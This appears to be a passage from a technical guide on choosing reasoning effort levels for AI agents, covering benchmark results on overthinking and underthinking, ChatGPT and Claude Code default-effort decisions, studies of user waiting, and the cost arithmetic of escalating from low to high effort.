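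Qi tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a very small model from Alibaba, on 200 such tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Qi prompted the model to think step by step within a limit. The software cut off the reasoning at that limit, added a line asking for the function call, and let the model write it. The table shows the percentage of tasks with each result.

| Reasoning limit (tokens) | Correct | Wrong function | Invented function | Wrong arguments | No readable call |
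|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.0 | 30.5 | 3.0 | 19.5 | 3.0 |
| 32 | 64.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 32.0 | 0.0 |
| 64 | 58.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 38.5 | 0.0 |
| 128 | 51.5 | 10.5 | 8.5 | 29.0 | 0.5 |
| 256 | 25.0 | 28.0 | 18.0 | 27.5 | 1.5 |
| 512 | 22.5 | 32.5 | 20.0 | 23.5 | 1.5 |

A sentence or so of reasoning almost eliminated wrong choices of function. Qi attributes this to the model using its first few words to identify what the task needs, which then leads to the function name. Brief reasoning did not make the arguments more accurate. Among tasks where the model chose the right function, it got the arguments right 69 percent of the time with no reasoning and 67 percent with 32 tokens. The share of wrong arguments in the table rises only because the model chose the right function in more tasks.

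Even at 32 tokens, reasoning hurt some tasks. It turned 60 failures into successes but also 20 successes into failures, which the 20-point gain in the total doesn't show.

With 256 tokens of reasoning, the model chose a wrong function or made one up in 46 percent of the tasks. When it chose the right function, it got the arguments right only 48 percent of the time. In a weather task, the model correctly chose the function that looks up weather by coordinates when it had 32 tokens, but with 256 it called `photosynthesis.process`, which was not on the list of available functions.

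That invented name may be a clue to what went wrong. Qwen2.5 used every token it was allowed on all 200 tasks, at every limit. Its reasoning probably drifted from the weather to another subject once it had nothing useful to add, and the added line then prompted it for a function call "based on the above reasoning". Qi argues that the decline reflects poor reasoning and not a forced overrun, because the model never tried to stop earlier. But the model may have filled the space because the prompt mentions a limit, in which case the test itself partly caused the decline.

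Results from Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, support this reading. It also did best with a 32-token limit, getting 86.0 percent of tasks right, compared with 29.5 percent without reasoning. With a 256-token limit, it ended its reasoning early in 68 percent of tasks, and its accuracy fell only to 66.5 percent. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which also never stopped early, fell from 82.5 percent at 32 tokens to 18.0 percent at 256.

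Two changes reduced the damage. When the software allowed only function names from the list, the smallest model's accuracy at 256 tokens rose from 25.0 to 58.0 percent, so most of its loss came from errors in choosing the name. The 7B model improved less, from 18.0 to 33.5 percent. Qi also tried a template that makes the model name the function first, which matched the accuracy of 32 tokens of free reasoning on both Qwen models and eliminated invented functions.

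The finding that brief reasoning works better doesn't carry over directly to current agents. Qi tested three small models from 2024 that reason because a prompt tells them to. Models like o1 learned to reason in training, and Qi expects their best limit could be well above 32 tokens. Each task was also a single decision, with all the necessary information in the prompt. In *CoworkerBench*, Claude Opus 5.5 at max effort averaged about 900 reasoning tokens per turn, far beyond the point where Qwen2.5 collapsed, and did much better than at low effort.

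### Whether current models show the same fall

Sun and colleagues' published results for every effort level roughly show the same curve for newer models. Accuracy on the competition maths problems did not collapse as effort increased. GPT-5.6 Luna got 25.3 percent right with reasoning off, 75.7 at low, 85.3 at medium, 94.7 at high and 96.7 at xhigh. Seven of the eight models did best, or tied for best, at the highest level tested. The exception, DeepSeek V4 Flash, fell from 97.3 percent at high to 95.3 at max, well within the uncertainty.

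Results on the agent tasks are less regular. On the corrected SWE-Bench Pro, five of the eight models did best at their highest reasoning level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved one task fewer at xhigh than at high. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 25 of 44 tasks at low and 22 at xhigh, and GLM-5.2 solved 24 at high and 19 at max. On Terminal-Bench, Kimi K3 solved 72 of 89 tasks at high and 65 at max.

Each of those drops comes from a single run per task, so any of them could be luck. Even if all are real, they are much smaller than the drop Qi measured. With current models, raising effort too far seems to risk losing a few tasks at the highest settings, plus the extra cost. High effort is unlikely to ruin an agent that works well at low effort.

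### Why longer reasoning can lower accuracy

Researchers call the pattern in Qi's table an inverted U because accuracy rises with the length of reasoning and then falls. The fall has two main explanations.

One way too much thinking can make an agent act worse is that errors add up. Splitting a problem into more steps makes each step easier but adds more chances to slip. Suppose a problem splits evenly into $N$ steps and each goes wrong with probability $1/N + 0.01$, where $1/N$ reflects the difficulty of the step and $0.01$ is a fixed chance of a slip. The chance of getting every step right is 24 percent with 2 steps, 31 percent with 10 and 22 percent with 50. Very capable models need fewer steps, so their accuracy peaks earlier.

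The other explanation is that the model loses track of its own earlier work. When a model writes a token, a mechanism called attention decides how much to draw on each earlier part of the text. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argue that attention spreads more thinly as the text gets longer, so the chance of a slip grows with every step. They write the error rate at step $d$ as

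$$\epsilon(d) = \epsilon_0 + \gamma\,\frac{d}{L_{\text{eff}}}$$

where $\epsilon_0$ is the starting error rate, and $\gamma / L_{\text{eff}}$ is how much the rate rises with each step. The chance of $m$ steps without an error is then at most

$$\exp\left(-m\,\epsilon_0 - \frac{\gamma\, m(m+1)}{2L_{\text{eff}}}\right)$$

The error rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o is estimated to start at 2 percent and rise by 0.1 percentage points per step. This gives a 50 percent chance of 22 correct steps in a row and a 10 percent chance of 50. If the error rate stayed at 2 percent, those chances would be 64 and 37 percent.

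Guo and colleagues tested models on puzzles that require putting a list into a given order by swapping neighbours. The models must track the exact order after every swap, and one mistake ruins the answer. On puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, twelve models got between 17 and 42 percent right by reasoning alone. When they could call a solver program, they got between 76 and 94 percent right.

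Guo and colleagues then tried to improve the reasoning itself. They argued that if the models tended to reason at the wrong length, encouraging longer reasoning should add more than 10 points, and training on solutions of the ideal length should add at least 5. Encouragement added about 0.8 points, and training Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on 5,000 such solutions added 0.9. They conclude that the models' design imposes a limit that instructions and training can't remove.

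This test is good evidence against the idea that models fail on these puzzles because of a bad habit about how much to write. It is weaker evidence about how errors build up, because a model with a constant error rate per step would also gain little from encouragement to write more. Guo and colleagues chose the 5-point and 10-point thresholds themselves and trained only one small model. They also found that telling the models the minimum number of swaps added 5.7 points on average, which meets their 5-point threshold for the explanation they reject.

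The main evidence for a growing error rate is that GPT-4o's accuracy fell faster on longer puzzles than a constant error rate would predict. However, the longer puzzles may also have been harder at each step. Guo and colleagues measured attention spreading out during reasoning in open models, but they estimate that this accounts for only about 11 percent of the rise in the error rate. They attribute the rest to weakening attention to the important parts of the text, which they didn't measure. They think both explanations probably play a part.

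The test also varied how many steps a puzzle needs, while an effort setting varies how much a model writes about the same task. A task that needs 40 exact steps won't get easier if the model reasons less. Passing the exact work to a program does help, and it did better than reasoning alone at every puzzle length. An agent can do the same by running the code instead of tracing it in its reasoning. Each result gives it a correct starting point, so earlier reasoning errors don't carry over.

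This applies to work where every detail must be exact, such as tracking a variable's value through a program. Guo and colleagues don't predict this for summaries, conversation or short word problems.

### Underthinking

An agent can also stop or act too soon. In the study by Żywot and colleagues, the planner had to find a line of dialogue from a video. Without thinking, it called a video tool that didn't exist and repeated the call 15 times until it ran out of turns. With thinking, it identified that there was no such tool and found the line with one web search.

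In *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink*, Mia and Amini (2026) tried to measure how often agents under-reason and over-reason. They define under-reasoning as too little reasoning, evidence gathering or checking for the task, and over-reasoning as continuing past what the task needs. Three small open models wrote final answers to 500 maths problems (MATH-500) and 165 GAIA questions, and GPT-4.1 labelled each run. The table gives percentages.

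| Benchmark | Model | Correct | Over-reasoning | Under-reasoning | Reached the token limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen3.5-4B | 87.6 | 68.0 | 8.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.8 | 19.8 | 22.0 | 14.2 |
| MATH-500 | Phi-4-reasoning | 92.4 | 89.4 | 4.8 | 96.4 |
| GAIA | Qwen3.5-4B | 12.1 | 38.2 | 37.0 | 45.5 |
| GAIA | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5.5 | 10.3 | 71.5 | 6.1 |
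| GAIA | Phi-4-reasoning | 11.5 | 35.2 | 62.4 | 99.4 |

The clearest result comes from Phi-4-reasoning, which reached the 4,096-token limit on 482 of the 500 maths problems. It got 92 percent of those right, so in many cases it had probably kept writing after finding the answer.

The under-reasoning figures are much harder to interpret. On GAIA, Phi-4-reasoning reached the limit on all but one question and wrote about 2,900 reasoning tokens on average, yet GPT-4.1 labelled 62 percent of its runs as under-reasoning. Many of these runs probably look unfinished because the software cut them off, and a higher limit might change the label. Every run with this label also had a wrong or incomplete answer. Under-reasoning may cause failure, or GPT-4.1 may be more likely to label reasoning as insufficient when the answer is poor.

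The study also compares different models, so it can't separate the effect of thinking from that of ability. Qwen3.5-4B chose the tools for all three models, averaging 0.93 tool calls per GAIA question. Since many GAIA questions take several steps to answer, the agent probably looked up too little before any of the three models began to write.

Low effort can also be worse than no reasoning at all. In tests by Sun and colleagues, Inkling solved 19 of the 44 corrected SWE-Bench Pro tasks with reasoning off, 11 at low effort and 24 at max. On Terminal-Bench, it solved 38 of 89 tasks with reasoning off and 28 at low effort. Qi, by contrast, found that a little reasoning beats none. One possible cause of Inkling's results is the training described in the first section, in which a low effort value meant a large penalty for every token. The model may have learned to take fewer actions as well as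 reason less, and so to stop sooner. Developers who want to use fewer tokens should therefore test low effort against no reasoning, and not assume that its performance falls between those of no reasoning and medium effort.

### Telling overthinking from underthinking

Overthinking and under-reasoning can look the same. Cuadron and colleagues count giving up early as overthinking, while Mia and Amini count stopping too soon as under-reasoning. An agent that writes pages of reasoning and then quits without opening a file fits both definitions. The label matters less than whether a different effort level would have helped, which the trajectory often shows.

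A developer can start from the decision that made the run fail and check whether the agent had the information it needed. If the agent had the information but misread it, more reasoning might help. If the agent could have gotten the information with one tool call but never made it, an instruction to look for the information would probably fix the problem with less compute than a higher effort level.

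An agent that replaces a correct version of its work with an incorrect one has gone on too long. Saving the files after each turn and grading every saved version will reveal these cases. If many failed runs would have passed at an earlier turn, a lower effort level or a clear stopping rule may be better than more thinking.

All of this works even when the provider hides the reasoning. Cuadron and colleagues couldn't read o1's reasoning tokens, so they based their three patterns on the agents' actions.

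## Choosing a default effort level when people are waiting

A developer can read a trajectory afterwards and see whether the agent thought too much or too little, but a product team has to choose a default effort level before it sees the requests, and most users keep that default. OpenAI and Anthropic each set a default and reversed it after hearing from users, with OpenAI moving to less thinking and Anthropic to more.

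### The ChatGPT router

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it gave ChatGPT a router, software that sends each question to either a quick model or a slower reasoning model. The router replaced a long list of models that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called a "very confusing mess". Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that many users resented the loss of control and that OpenAI had to repair faulty routing. From August 12, users could choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

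The router greatly increased the use of reasoning. Altman said that use of reasoning models had risen from under 1 percent to 7 percent among free users, and from 7 to 24 percent among Plus subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. But on December 11, 2025, OpenAI withdrew the router for free users and for subscribers to Go, a low-price plan. After that, they got the quick model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they selected Thinking from a menu.

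OpenAI said it wanted to maximize choice, and told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience. An anonymous source gave WIRED another reason, that the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily users because reasoning models can take minutes to answer.

That is weak evidence that slow answers drive people away. The Decoder doesn't report the size of the drop, and ChatGPT's models, personality and settings all changed during the same four months. OpenAI also had a financial motive, since reasoning answers cost more to produce. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* presented the change as a way to save money. Slowness and cost are both consistent with OpenAI keeping the router for Plus and Pro subscribers, who pay for their answers and may also ask harder questions.

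Later changes fit the idea that many people prefer speed. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the Standard and Light thinking times that paying users could select, because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It shortened Standard again on February 3, and in September it retired automatic switching for Plus and Pro too. Each change probably saved money as well, so we can't tell whether user preference or cost mattered more. Even a confirmed drop in daily use wouldn't show whether the slower answers were better.

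### The Claude Code default

Anthropic set the default effort to high when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, its coding agent, in February 2026. Some users complained that the model occasionally thought for so long that the interface looked frozen. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default to medium.

In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort gave "slightly lower intelligence with significantly less latency for the majority of tasks", according to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It also avoided occasional very long waits and made users' subscription allowances last longer. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added a notice at startup and an effort selector, but most users stayed on medium. On April 7, Anthropic made high effort the default again because users had said they would rather start with more intelligence and choose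 lower effort for simple tasks.

The complaints are weaker evidence against medium effort than this sequence suggests, because two other changes also made Claude Code worse that spring.

| Change in Claude Code | Introduced | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's older reasoning in sessions resumed after an hour | March 26 | April 10 |
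| Instruction to keep text between tool calls and final answers short | April 16 | April 20 |

Complaints from the first three weeks of March could reflect the lower default, while later ones could reflect the bug, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. Some complaints had nothing to do with the default. In Nolan (2026), *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, a research manager at Microsoft describes sloppy work with effort set to max.

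The best-known complaint also concerns a shift that began before Anthropic changed the default. An analysis, apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, described how Claude went from reading several files before an edit to editing almost at once between late February and early March, and needed more help from its user. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that the analysis probably misread some of its data, because Anthropic had hidden the full reasoning from users without reducing it.

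The people who complained were also a self-selected group. Nolan describes them as some of Anthropic's most prolific users, who probably give the agent harder work than most people do. The majority who kept medium may have been content with it, or may never have thought about the setting. They may also have been unable to tell that high effort would have done better, since a user sees only one result.

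Still, Anthropic's reversal is better evidence than OpenAI's in one respect. Anthropic went back to high effort even though this used more computing power and Nolan was reporting outages, stricter usage limits and speculation that the company was short of capacity. The complaints therefore probably mattered to Anthropic. OpenAI's reversal saved money, so it would have made sense even if users hadn't cared.

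### Quick questions and delegated work

The two products do different work, which probably explains much of the difference. OpenAI demonstrated an update with a typical chat question, asking whether someone could cycle across San Francisco after work without getting soaked. The user reads the answer in a few seconds and can ask again if it doesn't help. A coding agent may work for many minutes and change a dozen files, and its user may discover a mistake days later.

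A rough rule compares the time a higher effort level costs with the time it saves. Let $W$ be the extra wait, $f$ the share of the wait that the user loses, $\Delta p$ the increase in the chance of a correct result, and $R$ the time it takes to find and repair a wrong one. Leaving aside the price of tokens, the higher level saves the user time if

$$\Delta p \times R > f \times W$$

Suppose a reasoning model takes a minute longer to answer a chat question, the user waits the whole time, and asking again after a bad answer takes 30 seconds. The extra reasoning then takes more time than it can save, even if the slow answer is always right and the fast one always wrong.

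Suppose a coding agent takes 15 minutes longer at high effort, its user loses 30 percent of that time, or 4.5 minutes, and a wrong result takes two hours to find and fix. High effort is then worth it if it raises the success rate by more than 3.75 percentage points. "Slightly lower intelligence" could mean a difference larger or smaller than that.

Anthropic's tests may also have missed part of the gap. Its internal tests initially failed to reproduce the problems that users reported. Weeks of testing found nothing wrong with the April instruction to write less, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3 percent drop on one of them.

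The calculation for chat holds only if the user notices the mistake. If someone acts on a wrong answer about a drug dose or a tax deadline, $R$ stands for all the harm that follows, and a minute of thinking is worth the wait. The harm can also fall on someone other than the user. In the billing example from the first section, the fast edit saves the developer a few minutes but leaves the shop's customers with wrong receipts.

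The two companies also learned about different kinds of failure. A chatbot user who gets tired of waiting closes the window, which lowers daily use at once, but one who gets a plausible wrong answer may come back the next day. Programmers notice wrong answers when their code breaks, and they post about it. A team that watches only daily use will tend to choose too little thinking, and a team that listens mainly to its most demanding users may choose too much for everyone else.

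### What people do when an answer is slow

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, measured how waiting affects ordinary use of compar:IA, a French government site where visitors put one question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Busy servers made some answers slower than others of the same length from the same model, which let them separate the effect of waiting from that of a harder question.

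In 324,029 conversations, doubling the wait lowered the chance that a visitor asked a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from an average of 23.1 percent. Most of the loss came from the longest waits. Visitors were about equally likely to continue in groups with median waits of 10 to 40 seconds, but the rate was 0.9 points lower in a group that typically waited 55 seconds and 3.6 points lower in one that typically waited 111 seconds.

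Slower answers had no clear effect on whether visitors to compar:IA came back within a week. This suggests that an ordinary delay more often leads people to skip a follow-up question than to stop using the service. It doesn't refute WIRED's source, because the router could turn a wait of seconds into one of minutes, and compar:IA's visitors had come to compare models.

People's patience also depends on what they are used to. Chen and colleagues analysed 4.4 million ChatGPT replies from WildChat, a free service that recorded conversations with its users' consent. The median reply took 6 seconds. Most of the drop in continued conversations came between the fastest tenth of replies and the next tenth, so even a short delay made some people stop.

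Waiting can also make an answer look better than it is. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people completed writing or advice tasks with a chatbot whose replies began after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. GPT-4o wrote all the answers, so the delay added no thinking. On a seven-point scale, people who waited 2 seconds rated the answers 5.76 for thoughtfulness, compared with 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. The 2-second group also rated the answers less useful than the 9-second group did.

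These differences are only about a third of a point, and the participants were paid to finish their tasks, so they had little reason to leave. Of the 140 who noticed a delay, 31 percent took it as a sign that the AI was thinking, and 14 percent suspected a technical problem. About 45 percent said the delay made little or no difference.

Chen and colleagues found no such advantage for slow answers in the votes on compar:IA, but they did find that the way an answer appeared on screen had a large effect. The site sometimes replayed a stored answer almost instantly instead of showing a new one as the model wrote it. The same text won 57 percent of its decisive votes when visitors watched it appear gradually and 29 percent when it appeared all at once. Voters also called the instant version less complete and more often incorrect.

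A team that compares effort levels by having users rate the answers may therefore measure how fast the text appears as well as how good it is. Raters should see both answers presented in the same way and at the same speed. Adding a fake delay to a fast answer might improve its ratings slightly, but it would deceive users and waste their time.

### Waits of a minute or two

Agents often take longer to respond than a chatbot but less time than a coffee break. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) call these intervals micro-waits in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, which draws on interviews with 12 people at a large technology company who use agents every day. The interviewees' main problem was not knowing how long a wait would last. One person said the agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour".

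Ten of the 12 participants often watched the agent work to catch mistakes, though this usually felt like wasted time. Eleven switched to another task, and seven picked up their phones or opened social media, which often held their attention longer than they intended. One regularly missed when the agent finished, even while watching for it.

Pu and colleagues then built Sidecar, a chat panel that sits beside the running agent and can read its work. Users can ask it questions or draft their next instruction without disturbing the agent. In a test with 16 people, waits lasted a little over a minute with or without Sidecar, but having it cut the share of waiting time that participants spent away from the agent's tab from 35 percent to 13 percent. Participants also felt they made more progress with Sidecar.

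But participants reported more mental work with Sidecar, partly because they had to interpret its suggestions. The test was small, and participants knew researchers were observing them. Staying on the page is also a benefit only if the user has nothing better to do elsewhere, and one participant spent a wait answering a manager's questions.

Raising the effort level might turn a 10-second wait into a 90-second one, which is long enough to lose the user's attention but too short for them to do other work. Turning a 10-minute wait into a 15-minute one probably matters less, because the user has already left. A progress estimate would help but is hard to provide. Pu and colleagues tried having a model predict each wait and gave up because the predictions weren't accurate enough and tended to be too long.

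### Showing the reasoning, or cutting it short

A product can make a wait easier to accept by showing what the model is doing. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), participants who saw a chatbot's thinking on screen commonly took the thinking time as a sign of effort. When the display resembled an expert working through a problem, they described more trust in the chatbot and more willingness to accept its suggestions. That added trust is good for the product, but it helps users only if the suggestions are reliable.

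People disagree about how much reasoning they want to see. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) describes Hippo, a system that lays out a model's reasoning so users can inspect and change it. One participant had always wanted to edit a model's reasoning, while others saw no need to look at it. Most said they would want to double-check the reasoning if asking for real advice.

An agent's raw reasoning is often too dense to check. One of Pu and colleagues' interviewees caught an agent looking in the wrong folder and stopped it, but most found the text hard to follow. Sidecar instead listed decisions the agent had made without instructions, which helped participants notice gaps in their prompts. In the billing example, the developer would learn more from a line such as "moved rounding to the whole order and did not check other uses of the per-item tax" than from several hundred words of reasoning.

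Better progress displays might have solved part of Anthropic's problem in March, because an interface that shows steady activity doesn't look frozen, even at high effort. But they wouldn't have shortened the waits or reduced the tokens that counted against users' limits.

By December 2025, ChatGPT also let users end the thinking early with an "Answer now" button, which produces an immediate reply. The button can save a minute when the user realises that a rough answer is enough, which is information the model doesn't have. The Decoder argues that the button makes sense only for engagement figures and that anyone who wants quality should ignore it, but that seems too strong. Stopping early is still risky, because the user can't see whether the model was about to correct a mistake.

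OpenAI has added two less drastic options. Since November 2025, users have been able to interrupt a long query with new information, such as the width of a wall when shopping for a bookshelf, without losing the progress so far. And since October 2026, GPT-6 in ChatGPT can start answering while it continues to think or use tools, then add what it finds. Users get something to read sooner, although they may act on the first part before the model revises it. (Live conversation, where even a short pause is a problem, comes up in a later section.)

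### The slider and the Think button

In August 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users more visible control over how much thought goes into an answer. Plus and Pro subscribers got a slider, and free users got a Think button for harder questions. According to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), subscribers now get both quick and slow answers from one model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI wanted higher effort to feel like the same model taking longer, without the change of tone that came with switching models. Free users get GPT-5.6 Luna for both.

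The slider gives control to people who know when they need more thought, but evidence so far suggests they are a minority. Before the router, under 1 percent of free users' activity involved reasoning models, and in Claude Code most people kept the default even after Anthropic pointed out the alternative. Offering free users deeper reasoning may therefore cost OpenAI little, because few will choose it.

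An effort control also becomes less reliable when the provider changes how much thinking each setting allows. When OpenAI shortened its thinking times in January 2026, it accidentally reduced the Extended setting too, and didn't restore it until February 4. For more than three weeks, people who had asked for more thinking got less than before. OpenAI also says that thinking times aren't comparable across models, so a setting that worked well with one model may not suit the next.

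### Four choices for a product team

Teams can set a different default for each place in a product where users start a task. The August update, for example, changed only the Chat part of ChatGPT. It didn't change Work, OpenAI's agent for longer tasks, or Codex, its coding agent.

A fast default suits questions that users can easily ask again and whose answers they can judge for themselves. It also keeps costs down and conversations going. It is hardest to justify when users can't recognise a wrong answer, as with medical or legal questions. A team should check for such mistakes directly because they won't show up in usage figures.

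A slow default is easier to justify when work is hard to check and slow to repair, and Claude Code's users asked for one. The team should look at the slowest runs as well as the typical one, because occasional very long waits made Claude Code look frozen. It should also test the alternative on tasks as long as the ones users bring, because a small gap on short tests may grow on longer ones.

A user control works best as an addition to a good default. It should be easy to find, with a label that makes clear what the user gains and gives up, such as "about two minutes longer, for work that is hard to check". Teams also need to decide how long a choice lasts. ChatGPT's 2025 thinking-time toggle saved the user's choice for later questions, so someone who raised it for one hard problem would also wait longer for the next easy one. The control also has to be available to the people who need it.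 According to Nolan, Pro subscribers using Claude's desktop app could not change the default effort in April 2026.

Waiting matters much less when an agent works in the background. OpenAI released Work in July 2026 as an agent that users can leave running while still following its progress, answering its questions and approving important actions. If nobody is waiting for the result, the main drawback of high effort is the price of the extra tokens, so a team can reasonably choose it for difficult tasks.

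Users need to know that it's safe to leave while the agent works. The agent should ask its questions at the start, stop for approval only when it has to, and send a notice when it finishes. If it needs an answer five minutes after the user goes to lunch, it will wait for an hour. It also helps to show the plan first, because nobody will be there to notice if the agent looks in the wrong folder.

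## Starting at low effort and escalating after a failure

A default effort level applies to every task, easy or hard. There are three ways to set effort for each task instead. The model can read the task description and pick its own level. A router can predict how hard the task is and choose a level or a model to match, as ChatGPT's router did until OpenAI retired it. Or the agent can start at low effort and try again at high effort only if its result fails a check, such as a test suite. This third method, called escalation, doesn't require a prediction, but it requires two runs whenever the first one fails.

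### When escalation costs less than always using high effort

Let $c_L$ be the average cost of a low-effort run, $c_H$ the average cost of a high-effort run, and $p$ the share of tasks that low effort solves. With escalation, every task costs $c_L$, and the tasks that fail cost another $c_H$, so the expected cost per task is

$$c_L + (1-p)\,c_H$$

Always using high effort costs $c_H$. Escalation is therefore cheaper whenever

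$$c_L < p\,c_H$$

If a low-effort run costs $0.25 and a high-effort run costs $1.00, escalation costs the same on average as starting at high effort when low effort solves 25 percent of the tasks. The average cost per task falls to $0.65 if low effort solves 60 percent and rises to $1.15 if it solves only 10 percent.

The formula assumes that a high-effort run costs the same on every task. But the tasks that low effort solves are probably easier, so they would also have cost less at high effort, and escalation avoids high-effort runs only on those tasks. Escalation therefore saves money only if $c_L$ is less than $p$ times the average high-effort cost of the tasks that low effort solves. Suppose low effort solves 40 percent of the tasks, and those would cost $0.50 each at high effort, while the rest would cost $1.33. The average high-effort run still costs $1.00, so the formula predicts a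 saving of 15 percent, but escalation actually costs $1.05 per task, 5 percent more than always using high effort.

The same reasoning applies to adding a middle step. If a medium-effort run costs $0.50, trying it before high effort saves money only if it solves more than half of the tasks that failed at low effort.

Waiting time follows the same formula, with times in place of costs. In the 20-turn example from the section on costs, the fast run took 182 seconds and the slow run 1,082, so escalation shortens the average wait if fast mode solves more than 17 percent of the tasks. If it solves 60 percent, the average wait falls from 1,082 seconds to 615, but the other 40 percent of tasks take 1,264 seconds, three minutes longer than if the agent had started in slow mode.

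Starting with a smaller model can save compute but take longer. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues, 2026) simulated escalation from a small model to a large one, using recorded runs on 466 SWE-bench Verified tasks. GLM-4.7-Flash, which has 30 billion parameters, tried each task first. If it failed the tests or ran out of time, GLM-4.7, which has 355 billion, started the task over. This used 16.4 percent less GPU time than giving every task to the large model, because the small model needed fewer GPUs, but the average time per task rose from 41.6 minutes to 84.5. The large model accounted for at most 41.6 minutes of that average, so the small model must have taken at least 42.9. Escalation would therefore have been slower even if the small model had solved every task in that time.

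Zhou and colleagues argue that reaching a time limit on the small model is a useful sign that a task is difficult, because tasks the model can solve tend to finish early. However, the biggest saving came with a two-hour limit, which was already the maximum for any run, so test failures probably caused most of the escalations to the large model.

### Results on agent tasks

Sun and colleagues simulated escalation using the runs recorded in their comparison of effort levels. Each model tried a task at its lowest reasoning level and, if it failed, started over at its highest. This succeeded at least as often as always using the highest level, for all eight models on all four benchmarks. The median saving across models was 25.3 percent on the competition maths problems, 41.5 percent on GPQA's science questions and 15.5 percent on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro.

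On Terminal-Bench, all eight models solved more tasks with escalation, but four of them cost more to run. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 83.0 to 88.6 percent, a gain of about five tasks, and its cost fell by 17.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 76.1 to 83.0 percent and Kimi K3 from 73.0 to 84.3 percent. The table shows the change in cost compared with always using the highest effort level, first for the API bill alone and then with the cost of the user's waiting time added.

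| Model | API bill | API bill and waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | −30.5% | −19.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −17.4% | −26.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −8.7% | −18.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | −4.8% | −19.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +8.2% | −5.1% |
| Inkling | +11.5% | +7.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | +38.8% | +20.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +88.3% | +54.2% |

Escalation almost doubled DeepSeek V4 Flash's bill. Even if every low-effort run had failed, the total would have been the cost of the low-effort runs plus the cost of the runs at max, so the low-effort runs must have cost at least 88 percent as much as the runs at max. Starting at low effort could therefore save almost nothing. GLM-5.2 has no reasoning level below high, so its first attempt was already expensive.

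Escalation saved less than the simple formula predicts, even with GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks the model solved at every effort level, a run at xhigh cost 2.51 times as much as a run at low. It solved 76.4 percent of all tasks at low, so the formula predicts a saving of about 37 percent, roughly twice the actual saving. One likely reason, as noted above, is that the tasks left for the second run are the expensive ones.

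Developers can estimate how much they would save by running a sample of tasks once at each effort level and adding up the recorded costs, as Sun and colleagues did. Adding up recorded costs is safer than multiplying averages because it keeps the link between a task's difficulty and its cost.

### Why a second attempt alone raises success

The success rates are weaker evidence for escalation than they seem. Sun and colleagues counted a task as solved if either the low-effort run or the high-effort run solved it, so escalation was certain to solve at least as many tasks as high effort alone. Only the cost comparison could have counted against escalation.

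Escalation also gets two attempts, while fixed high effort gets one. An agent with a 50 percent chance of solving a task on each attempt will solve it 75 percent of the time if it can retry after a failure at the same effort level. To separate the effect of the second attempt from the effect of more thinking, Sun and colleagues used the repeated runs from DeepSWE, the benchmark of 113 long programming tasks. They compared escalation with two policies that retry at the same level. The table gives the success rate and average cost per task.

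| Model | Low, then low | Low, then xhigh | xhigh, then xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7%, $0.61 | 64.6%, $1.69 | 72.0%, $2.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 |
| GLM-5.2 (high and max) | 52.7%, $4.78 | 57.5%, $5.50 | 61.5%, $6.14 |

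When both policies get two attempts, escalation does 3 to 14 points worse than high effort for every model but costs 10 to 38 percent less. Whether the savings are worth it depends on the model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, moving from two low-effort attempts to escalation costs about $12 for each additional task solved, and moving from escalation to two xhigh attempts costs about $73. For Luna, moving from escalation to two xhigh attempts costs less than a dollar per additional task, so a developer has little reason to start at low effort.

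A failure at low effort doesn't always call for more thinking. *CodeRescue* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared three responses to a failed attempt by a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, on single programming problems: repairing the code using the error message, starting again with a new plan, or passing the problem and the error to the larger GPT-5.4. The table gives results for 360 failures that at least one of these responses could fix.

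| Response to the failure | Solved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Small model repairs its code | 27.5% | $0.0012 |
| Small model starts again | 45.3% | $0.0016 |
| Large model takes over | 68.6% | $0.0072 |
| Trained router chooses | 81.7% | $0.0055 |

In a larger sample of 720 such failures, 45 percent could be fixed only by the large model and 28 percent only by the small model. The router, a small model that He and colleagues trained on thousands of earlier failures, did better than using the same response every time because it chose different responses for different failures. With a tighter budget, it still solved 71.7 percent, at 35 percent of the cost of always using the large model.

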